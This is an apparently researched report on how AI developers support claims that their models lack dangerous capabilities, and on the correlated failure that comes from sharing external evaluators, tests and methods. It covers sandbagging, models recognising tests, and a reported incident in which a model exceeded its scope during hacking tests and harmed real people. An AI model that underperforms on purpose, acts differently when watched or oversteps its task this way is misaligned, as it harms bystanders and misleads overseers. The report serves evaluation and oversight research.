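# Shared evaluators and correlated failure in AI developers' claims that their models lack dangerous capabilities

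## What an inability claim is and who checks it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or to help someone make a biological weapon. When the results are not alarming, the company often cites them to support an *inability claim*, which is a claim that the model is safe in some respect because it cannot do something dangerous. Developers run many of the tests themselves. For others they use *external evaluators*, which are government bodies, companies or non-profits outside the developer. There are few of these, and competing developers rely on some of the same ones, so a mistake by such a *shared evaluator* could undercut several developers' claims at once.

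### Safety cases

The fullest way to state an inability claim is to put it in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety rules in energy and transport had mostly specified how companies should design their products. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics doubted that following such rules made a company think hard about how its own system might fail. Under a safety case approach, the system is presumed unsafe until the company has argued otherwise.

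Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their sketch for an AI model, the scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. Practitioners mostly think safety cases make systems safer, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence of this, and some critics think they create false assurance.

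Inability is one of four arguments that a safety case for AI can use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). An inability argument is attractive because, if it is correct, safety does not depend on safeguards.

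Most inability claims are never written up as a safety case. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, by staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument implicitly. Several developers have since stopped making this claim for certain risks. Where they still make it, the claim depends on the same premises whether or not anyone writes them down.

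### The premises of the claim

AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, set out the premises for one risk, hacking, in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check against evidence. It first separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Nobody can write a test in advance for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so for novel attacks the developer has to monitor the model after release and be ready to take it offline. The inability argument covers only conventional attacks, and it holds only if five things are true.

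First, the developer must have described the threat correctly. Goemans and colleagues build each *risk model* from an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tests the easiest routes to harm, on the reasoning that a model too weak for those is too weak for the rest. This reasoning fails if there is an easier route that nobody listed. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro drew this objection. DeepMind argued that a model with aims of its own would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of the two. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) counters with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.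 It happened without any concealment, through access to a privileged system and a lapse in ordinary checks.

Next, the test tasks must stand in for the real harm. Evaluators won't test a model by having it attack a real power station, so they use *proxy tasks*. In the cyber template these are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set tests whether the model can discover vulnerabilities and another whether it can exploit them. The pass mark is based on human performance. The concern is that a model could raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, so the evaluators need to know how both would score without the model's help. Evaluators then infer that a model that cannot do the exercises cannot help with a real attack. *Declare and Justify*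 (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) observes that this inference holds only if the attack cannot be carried out without the skill that the exercise measures.

The third premise concerns *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Evaluators can improve a score by rewording prompts, giving the model tools, allowing more attempts or training it further on the task. Better tooling once raised the same model's score from 5 to 71 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws. Goemans and colleagues say the effort should depend on the attacker. A test about amateurs needs less than a test about a nation state, which may have a private collection of vulnerabilities to train on. For the most demanding cases, they want evaluators to keep revising their methods until no known technique is expected to improve the score much.

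The model must also not have deliberately underperformed in the test, which is called *sandbagging*. The main remedy is to train the model on worked solutions, because a model that could already do the task should then start doing it. According to Clymer and colleagues, this can fail if there are too few examples, the training goes badly, the model is good at a different strategy from the one in the examples, or a sufficiently advanced model resists the training. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the day could sandbag, but a developer making a claim about a newer model has to make that case again.

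Finally, an inability claim holds only if nothing people add after release raises the model's ability by much. Users build new tools around models, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) are public. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a buffer for a year of gains from better prompts and tools, plus some additional training, and requires a new safety case once gains exceed that buffer. A model just below the danger level leaves little room for a buffer, and AISI accepts that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold.

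The argument holds only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 95 percent chance and treats them as independent should give the whole argument about a 77 percent chance.

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. If the model breaks into the practice system, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, the result shows only that this tester, with these tools and this much time, did not get it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests set a lower bound on ability and never an upper one. They acknowledge that this matters less for misuse, because the developer needs to know only the most that a likely attacker could get out of the model, not the most it could ever do. But that still requires the evaluators to be better at elicitation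 than the attackers, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluators are. A test result is a *miss* if it fails to show a dangerous capability that the model has, and a *false alarm* if it credits the model with one it lacks.

External evaluators can help with every premise, though more with some than others. The table lists the outside evidence relevant to each, based mostly on the cyber template.

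| Premise | What outsiders can contribute |
|---|---|
| The developer described the threat correctly | Their own analysis of likely attacks, or a check of the developer's analysis |
| The tasks stand in for the real harm | Validation of the tasks and pass marks; scores from human volunteers |
| Elicitation was good enough | Independent test results; a review of the developer's methods and transcripts |
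| The model did not hold back | Results from further training on the tasks, if the evaluator has permission to train the model |
| Later additions will not matter much | Monitoring after release; advice on how large a buffer to leave |

An ordinary pre-release test report mainly provides evidence about elicitation. It describes how the evaluator tried to get the model to do something dangerous and how far the model got. The report supports the premises about the threat and the tasks only if the evaluator also examined them, rather than just using a ready-made test. Because it covers one version of a model in one period, it can offer little more than an opinion about later additions.

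### Who the evaluators are

Government institutes have the most official standing. Besides AISI in the UK, there is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that now has a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the two institutes' tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as examples of deeper access than most outsiders get. The institutes are independent of the developers but not of governments, and signs of this appeared in the autumn of 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an account of a request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office.

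When a developer hires a contractor to evaluate its models, it chooses the firm, pays it and agrees the work with it, which is a clear conflict of interest even if everyone behaves well. Anthropic, for instance, has partnered with the consulting company Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research typically test by invitation. This may remove the fee, but the developer can still decline to invite them again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

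The field of evaluators is small because rigorous testing requires rare expertise, a great deal of computing power and privileged access to unreleased models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds this ability concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations. Demand for their work is growing. An Illinois law requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading American developers agreed in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month. Unless new evaluators of comparable skill appear quickly, more developers will rely on the same few.

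### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation begins with an agreement about access, confidentiality and publication. The developer then gives the evaluator a pre-release version of the model, usually through an API, which lets the evaluator send requests to the model over the internet while it stays on the developer's machines.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With *black-box* access, the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and lets the evaluator train it on their own data. *White-box* access gives the evaluator full access to the model. Most outside evaluators get only black-box access. This weakens the argument for inability, because the best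 evidence against sandbagging comes from training the model on the tasks, which black-box access does not allow. Some evaluators receive a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so they can distinguish refusal from inability.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week in 2025. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or build tools to suit the model, so they rely on public benchmarks and shared collections of prompts. A short deadline therefore makes each evaluation shallower. It also makes different evaluators' work more alike, because the same material is readily available to all of them.

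The evaluator runs the tasks, reads transcripts to see why attempts failed, adjusts the prompts and tools, and compares the scores with the human baselines. It may also ask for the developer's own results. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones, which is useful to know but is still the developer's word. The evaluator then writes a report, which the developer often summarises in the document that accompanies the model's release. The model may have changed between the test and the release.

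Since March 2026 a few evaluators have worked inside the companies instead. METR placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends making such visits continuous. But the first two visits examined the monitoring and behaviour of AI agents inside the companies, and did not set out to establish what a model is unable to do.

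### What developers can share

Two developers' claims may depend on the same evaluating organisation, test or elicitation method. These are easy to confuse, but in practice developers sometimes share one without the others.

Sharing an *organisation* means that the same evaluator examined both models. If its staff misunderstand a threat, or its grading software has a bug, the error can affect all its evaluations. Sharing a *test* means that both models were given the same tasks, whoever ran them. AISI, a contractor and the developer's own staff could all use one set of hacking exercises, and if those exercises leave out a skill that real attackers need, all three evaluations will miss it. Sharing a *method* means that the testers tried to bring out the models' abilities in the same way, with the same tools, the same limit on attempts and the same procedure for further training. The results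 can then err in the same direction even if the organisations and tasks differ.

Using different evaluators does not guarantee independent results. Suppose developers A and B use one evaluator and developer C uses another, but both evaluators use the same software to run models on long tasks. The software stops the models too early, so all three fail the hacking exercises, and all three developers report that an independent evaluator found no dangerous ability.

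In their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues suggest drawing exercises from Cybench, a public collection, and count adherence to METR's published guidelines as evidence that elicitation was adequate. Both suggestions are sensible, because a recognised standard protects against a developer who picks easy tests or makes a half-hearted effort at elicitation. But developers who follow this advice will all use the same exercises and guidelines, and so will share any flaws in them.

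If a shared organisation, test or method turns out to be faulty, every developer that relied on it loses a reason for believing its claim. The claim fails unless the developer has other evidence that the fault does not affect. This does not mean the model is dangerous. Developers A and B may well be right that their models cannot hack a power station, while developer C is wrong.

If an evaluation wrongly finds a dangerous capability, somebody will probably notice, because the developer has a strong incentive to dispute the result and can search the transcripts for the mistake. Nobody has a reason to look for a mistake when the evaluation misses a capability the model has, because the developer hoped the model would fail the test. When a competitor's model fails the same test, the two results appear to confirm each other.

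## Which testers, tests and methods the developers have in common

Most public information about who tests what comes from *system cards*, the technical documents that developers release with their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is a detailed recent example. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model under two names. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to vetted users with some of the safeguards relaxed. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. It relied on outsiders to different degrees for biology, AI research and hacking, so an outsider's mistake would damage some of its claims much more than others.

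### What outsiders contributed to Anthropic's claims

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's safety policy sets two *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, so it claims only that the model has not reached CB-2.

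SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked on all three automated tests for CB-1. It worked with Deloitte and Signature Science on a pair of long virology tasks, and with the Center for AI Safety on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of illustrated virology questions. In the third test, which is SecureBio's own, a model has to design DNA fragments that get past the checks of gene-synthesis companies. Both automated tests for CB-2 came from a partnership with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one the model designs RNA sequences, and in the other it predicts which altered virus shells will assemble. A flaw in how SecureBio thinks about its subject could therefore affect three of the five tests, and a similar flaw at Dyno could affect the other two.

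Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's mark for notable ability on both of Dyno's tests, so the reliance on Dyno matters less than one might expect. The evidence that the model falls short of CB-2 comes from people who worked with it. Biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, where 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, gave five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists'. Anthropic still concluded that the model lacked the original ideas and strategic judgement that CB-2 requires.

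The CB-2 claim depends on a panel of experts whom Anthropic does not name. Few people know enough about biological weapons to do this work. If the same specialists advise several developers, those developers could share one group's assumptions about what makes a weapon hard to build, even if they use different tests. Readers cannot tell from the system card whether the developers share specialists. The panel also worked mostly with an earlier, "helpful-only" version of the model. Anthropic suspects that this version was somewhat weaker in the relevant ways than the final one, and says this modestly lowers its confidence.

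METR was the outside evaluator for the automation of AI research. It had ten business days of access, half of what the European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. METR gave the model three tasks: open-ended research with a written report, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. The model did impressively in the contest, although METR thought its training might have targeted similar tasks. It was below expert level on the other two. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

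METR reached its own judgement, but it relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It did not set out to verify whether the model met any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Anthropic gives two reasons of its own for the claim. Its staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing its researchers, and its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of research due to AI. Many of those measures are secret. A fault in this kind of evidence would not affect OpenAI's or Google's claims, but outsiders can do little to find one.

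METR's later work suggests how much access matters. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, METR (2026) again used API access and information from Anthropic, under an unpaid agreement that let the company review and edit the text before METR signed off. METR was uncertain but thought full automation of AI research unlikely. In the same month it published a separate assessment that drew on far more internal information. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, just below a doubling, and possibly as much as 3. These estimates are much more worrying than the summary of the short test, and Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the threshold.

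For hacking, the Mythos 5.1 card contains no outside test of what the model can do. Anthropic did hire Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs to try to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards, and Gray Swan, another testing company, ran an automated attacker against them. That is useful evidence about safeguards, but an inability claim has to hold without them. The evidence on ability comes from four tests that Anthropic ran itself:

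- ExploitBench, a public benchmark, gives the model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.
- ExploitGym, also public, has 869 known flaws in a wider range of software.
- OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic built from a Google project, asks the model to find flaws in open-source programs and exploit them.
- Firefox 147, which Anthropic developed with Mozilla, starts from 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser.

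Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 is below the upper of its two cyber tiers. A model in the upper tier can run entire operations alone, develop new offensive techniques and adapt to keep its access to a system. All four tests concern software flaws, and three of them give the model the flaw, or a crash caused by it, at the start. None requires the model to move through a network. A model could therefore have upper-tier abilities that these tests would not reveal.

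University researchers built ExploitGym, another shared test, with collaborators from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models sometimes break in through a different flaw from the one they were given, so a judge checks which flaw they used. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the model under test. Anthropic's published figures count only break-ins that used the intended flaw. That is a fair way to score a benchmark, but any developer who uses this count to measure danger will underestimate it, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

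### How hard the testers tried

System cards are most specific about elicitation when they give the limits on time, attempts and computing. The table shows what Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1.

| Test | Source of the test | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| RNA design | Dyno | 2 hours of tool use, 1 million tokens, 8 attempts; a second version allowed 24 hours and 2 million tokens |
| Virus shell prediction | Dyno | 24 hours of tool use, 2 million tokens, 8 attempts per condition, no internet |
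| ExploitBench | Outside researchers | 300 turns, 5 trials per flaw in each of two modes |
| ExploitGym | Universities with three developers | Separate runs of 2 and 6 hours |
| Firefox 147 | Anthropic and Mozilla | 5 trials per category of crash |
| AI research tasks | METR | 10 business days of access in total |

Anthropic ran ExploitBench in two modes, and the results give some idea of how much a small change in testing can affect a score. In the first mode, the model made one uninterrupted attempt. In the second, the testing software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early, and the average rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16 steps towards a full exploit. Anthropic used the benchmark's standard software in both modes rather than tools built around its own model, which makes its scores easier to compare with other developers'.

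Developers can also use a test of the same name in different ways, so two companies' VCT scores may not come from quite the same test. Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT to allow for the thinking settings of newer models. Its model Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, so their order reversed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, since both models are far above the experts' average of 0.221. But a change of that size could matter for a model near a pass mark.

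Other faults in a test affect every developer that uses it. Anthropic plans to stop reporting SecureBio's DNA test because the scores may be a poor measure of whether the designs would work. The automatic grader can reject a valid approach and can pass a design that would not produce a functioning virus. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, but given these faults that result is only weak reassurance, and a similar score would be equally weak reassurance for any other developer.

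### Where the developers overlap

Other developers have named several of the same organisations. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI described outside work by SecureBio on biology, Pattern Labs on hacking, METR on autonomy and Apollo Research on deception. The British and American government institutes tested its safeguards. Pattern Labs is now called Irregular, and a testing error it made in 2026 affected four developers. The trade publication Forkast reports findings from AISI and Apollo on OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. Google named AISI, Apollo and two private firms, Vaultis and Dreadnode, when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 included results on the VCT and Cybench, the public collection of hacking exercises.

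The table compares these. Because the documents differ in age and detail, a dash does not mean that a developer has never used the evaluator.

| Evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 | GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 | – |
| CAISI | Earlier models | GPT-5 | – | – |
| METR | Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 | GPT-5 | – | – |
| Apollo Research | – | GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 | – |
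| SecureBio, or a test it helped make | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5 | – | Grok 4 |

Anthropic and OpenAI share four of the five testers on this list. Google is known to share AISI and Apollo with them. xAI is known to share a test with them, but none of the listed testers. Chinese developers also have some overlap with this group, since the British and American institutes jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3.

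Developers that share an evaluator in the table do not always rely on it for the same inability claim. An error by METR about AI research would not affect a claim about hacking. When AISI tests whether safeguards hold, as it did for GPT-5, the results are not evidence that the model lacks an ability. Overlap is most worrying where two developers use the same evaluator for the same risk and have little other evidence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims about AI research come closest to this, although Anthropic, at least, puts more weight on its own experience than on METR's tests.

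Sharing an evaluator also has a benefit, because the evaluator can run the same test on competitors' models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did this after Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's hacking tests. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The AISI researchers found similar results in other providers' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. A single developer could not easily have learned this. But every model faced versions of one scenario, so an artefact of that scenario could look like a trait of all the models.

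Testers at different companies also share the problem that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The two figures come from different methods, so they do not show that the models are equally aware. Both concern tests of behaviour, but a model that can recognise those tests may also recognise a capability test and hold back. Changing the evaluator would not prevent this unless the new test were harder to recognise.

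OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its results can show. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less *monitorable* than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to tell what the model is doing by watching it. This would also affect evaluators at any organisation who read the model's reasoning to find out why it failed a task.

### Shared suppliers behind the evaluators

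Even government testers, which seem the most independent of developers, use outside suppliers. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, chose the data company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. The two were to develop the test methods together. Scale also works for developers, and Meta bought 49 percent of it in June 2025.

Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 included three tests that Scale helped to create: SWE-bench Pro for programming, Humanity's Last Exam for difficult academic questions and MASK for honesty. None of these directly measures a dangerous capability, so an error in one would not overturn a claim that the model lacks one. But when a developer and a government institute agree, both could in some cases be using Scale's methods.

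Dependence on shared software is more widespread. AISI released Inspect, a free framework for building and running evaluations, in May 2024. METR, which had its own system, later moved to Inspect. A fault in Inspect could therefore lower scores at both organizations, but sharing it is probably still worthwhile because anyone can examine the code, and a bug in widely used software is more likely to be found than one in a company's private program.

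Developers also borrow statistical methods. An index from the research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the index, which uses internal results. If the method of combining scores were misleading, using internal results would not correct it.

An evaluator's default settings can affect tests as widely as its software can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI normally allowed models to use the internet in its hacking tests. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The fault was in containment, not in measuring ability, but the default applied across AISI's hacking tests, whichever developer had supplied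 the model. AISI has since changed the default.

### When an evaluator loses access

The incident also led Anthropic to pause some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A shared evaluator can deprive developers of evidence by getting a result wrong or by not testing at all. In the autumn of 2026, AISI twice missed the chance to test new models before release.

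*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 9 September 2026) describes the first case in which AISI did not help evaluate an Anthropic model before release. The reason is unclear. American officials had also reviewed Mythos 5, and Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organisations, but AISI still tested it.

AISI's absence meant that a type of test was missing, as well as a second opinion. AISI had tested Mythos 5 on a simulated network, and none of the four hacking tests that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1 includes such a task. The evidence on the behaviour that had caused the July incident also came from Anthropic, which found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5, as eWeek reports. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict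 real-world behaviour.

The second case affected two competitors at once. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked that American officials review new models before AISI did, and the request covered all three. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official called the request standing policy for new frontier models from American companies. A single request from a third party took the same source of evidence away from both developers, without any technical mistake by AISI.

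The administration soon reversed the policy, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Politico had described the original request as one to wait until the Americans had finished, while the Telegraph described it as a request not to share models with AISI before release. The difference may be small in practice, because a developer in a hurry will not delay a release so that a second government can start its tests. By November AISI was testing again in some form. Mowshowitz lists a section on its work in the alignment chapter of the system card for Mythos 5.2.

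Losing a tester is in one way less dangerous than having a bad one, because it adds no false result to the record, but the gap is easy to overlook. The chapters on biology, autonomy and hacking in the Mythos 5.1 card name no government evaluator. Only a reader who knew that AISI usually tested Anthropic's models would notice, and a reader who assumed it had done so again would be more confident than the evidence allowed. The loss also makes the developers more dependent on the remaining testers. If two companies both use METR and AISI, and AISI drops out, a mistake by METR is less likely to be caught at either company.

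American testing could fill some of the gap that AISI left. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI reportedly agreed to testing in May 2026, which could make CAISI the most widely shared evaluator. The following month President Trump directed officials to write tests of hacking ability, and the White House finished them at the start of August. Participation is voluntary, and the official who announced the tests did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Without published results, the tests may inform the developers and the US government, but outsiders cannot tell whether they fill the gap or repeat tests that developers already run.

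Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself without an invitation, demand access to them and, since 2 August 2026, fine companies that refuse. A request from the US government could not lawfully suspend these powers for models sold in Europe. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models, but for the most demanding tests it would have to choose from the same small group as everyone else.

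## What probability theory says about claims that share a tester

Developers can rely on the same outside evaluators in two ways. Several evaluators may test one model, as when METR, SecureBio and a government institute all examine the same release. The danger is that they all miss the same thing and the developer takes their agreement as proof. Or one evaluator may test several developers' models, as METR has done for Anthropic and OpenAI. A single mistake can then mislead all the developers at once, although the chance that at least one of them gets a wrong result may be lower than if each used a different evaluator.

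Both cases depend on how often errors occur together. Two errors are independent if knowing whether one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other, and the chance of both is then the product of their separate chances. Two independent evaluators who each miss a dangerous capability one time in ten will both miss it one time in a hundred. Much of the reassurance of a second opinion comes from this multiplication, which is wrong if the errors have a common source.

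### Several evaluators, one model

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and evaluators A and B miss it with probabilities pA and pB. The chance that both miss it is

Pr(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

The first term is the chance that both evaluators miss if they are independent. The second depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss together. The square root is the product of the two evaluators' standard deviations, since a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). If both miss rates are 0.10, the square root is 0.09. The chance that both miss then rises linearly from 0.01 at ρ = 0, through 0.055 at ρ = 0.5, to 0.10 at ρ = 1, where the second evaluator adds nothing.

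Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, apply this reasoning to audits of AI agents. For larger groups they borrow a correction from survey sampling, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. It gives the *effective number of evaluators*, which is how many fully independent evaluators would give as much information as the n partly dependent ones in use:

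effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four evaluators with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 4/(1 + 3ρ), or 1.6, independent evaluators. Nine would be equivalent to 1.8, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of AI judges overlap. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Five judges provided 90 percent of that. Classifying sentences is very different from testing for hacking skills, but evaluators also use AI models to grade transcripts, and a panel of graders from different companies would look more independent than it is.

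The effective number compares how much the average of n results would vary with and without correlation. It does not give the chance that all the evaluators miss. Treating the four evaluators as 1.6 independent ones, each with a miss rate of 0.10, would put that chance at about 0.025. If the correlation comes from one fault that makes all four miss, the actual chance is about 0.053. The chance that all four miss therefore depends on why their errors are correlated, as well as how strongly.

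### One evaluator, several models

Engineers call several failures produced by one fault a *common-cause failure*. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital controls in nuclear power plants, explains that such a failure needs both a cause and a *coupling factor* that lets the cause reach more than one component. In AI testing, the cause might be software that stops a model before it has finished, and the coupling factor would be the evaluator's use of that software to test every client's model.

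The simplest way to put this into numbers is the *common-shock model*. With probability γ (gamma), a shared fault makes the evaluator miss the capability in every model. If there is no shared fault, the evaluator misses it in each model separately, with probability q. The overall chance of a miss for any one model is then

p = γ + (1 − γ)q

The ratio γ/p is the *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with other components. Karl Fleming introduced it in 1975, and according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default way to model common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

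Suppose four developers' models all have the same dangerous capability, a shared evaluator has a 0.10 probability of missing it in any given model, and the beta factor is 0.8. Then γ is 0.08, and q must be about 0.022 for the total miss probability to be 0.10. The table compares this shared evaluator with four independent ones that have the same miss rate.

| Models in which the capability is missed | Four independent evaluators | One shared evaluator |
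|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 84.3% |
| One | 29.2% | 7.5% |
| Two | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Three | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |
| All four | 0.01% | 8.0% |

The average number of misses is 0.4 in both columns, but misses are more likely to occur together when the models share an evaluator. Sharing lowers the chance of at least one miss from 0.34 to 0.16 and raises the chance of a miss on all four models from 0.0001 to 0.08, an 800-fold increase.

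Suppose someone discovers one of the misses, perhaps because a user gets the released model to do something it had appeared unable to do in testing. If the evaluators are independent, the chance of a miss remains 0.10 for each of the other three models. If the developers share an evaluator, the chance that it also missed the capability rises to 0.80 for each of them. The other developers should then doubt their own clean results, even though nothing about their models has changed.

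By contrast, if the evaluator detects the capability in one model, that rules out the shared fault and lowers the chance that it misses the capability in the next model from 0.10 to 0.022. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence when the evaluator's method has recently worked on another developer's model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends testing the method on a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but hardly ever report how often their tests detect them.

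### Which arrangement is safer

If a single missed model is enough to cause the harm, sharing a tester is better than using separate ones, because it lowers the chance of at least one miss from 0.34 to 0.16. A group that wants help with a weapon, for example, needs only one model that can provide it.

If one correct detection would warn everyone, sharing an evaluator is worse than using independent ones. Developers often reach similar levels of capability within months of each other, so a finding about one model might lead the others to retest theirs or add safeguards as a precaution. The worst case is then that nobody gets a warning. This would almost never happen with four independent evaluators, but it happens 8 percent of the time with the shared one. This argument for independence depends on the other developers hearing the warning and acting on it.

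There are cases in between. If the harm is proportional to the number of missed models, sharing a tester makes no difference to the average harm. If it takes two missed models to overwhelm society's defences, sharing is already worse, because the probability of that happening is 8.3 percent with a shared tester and 5.2 percent without one.

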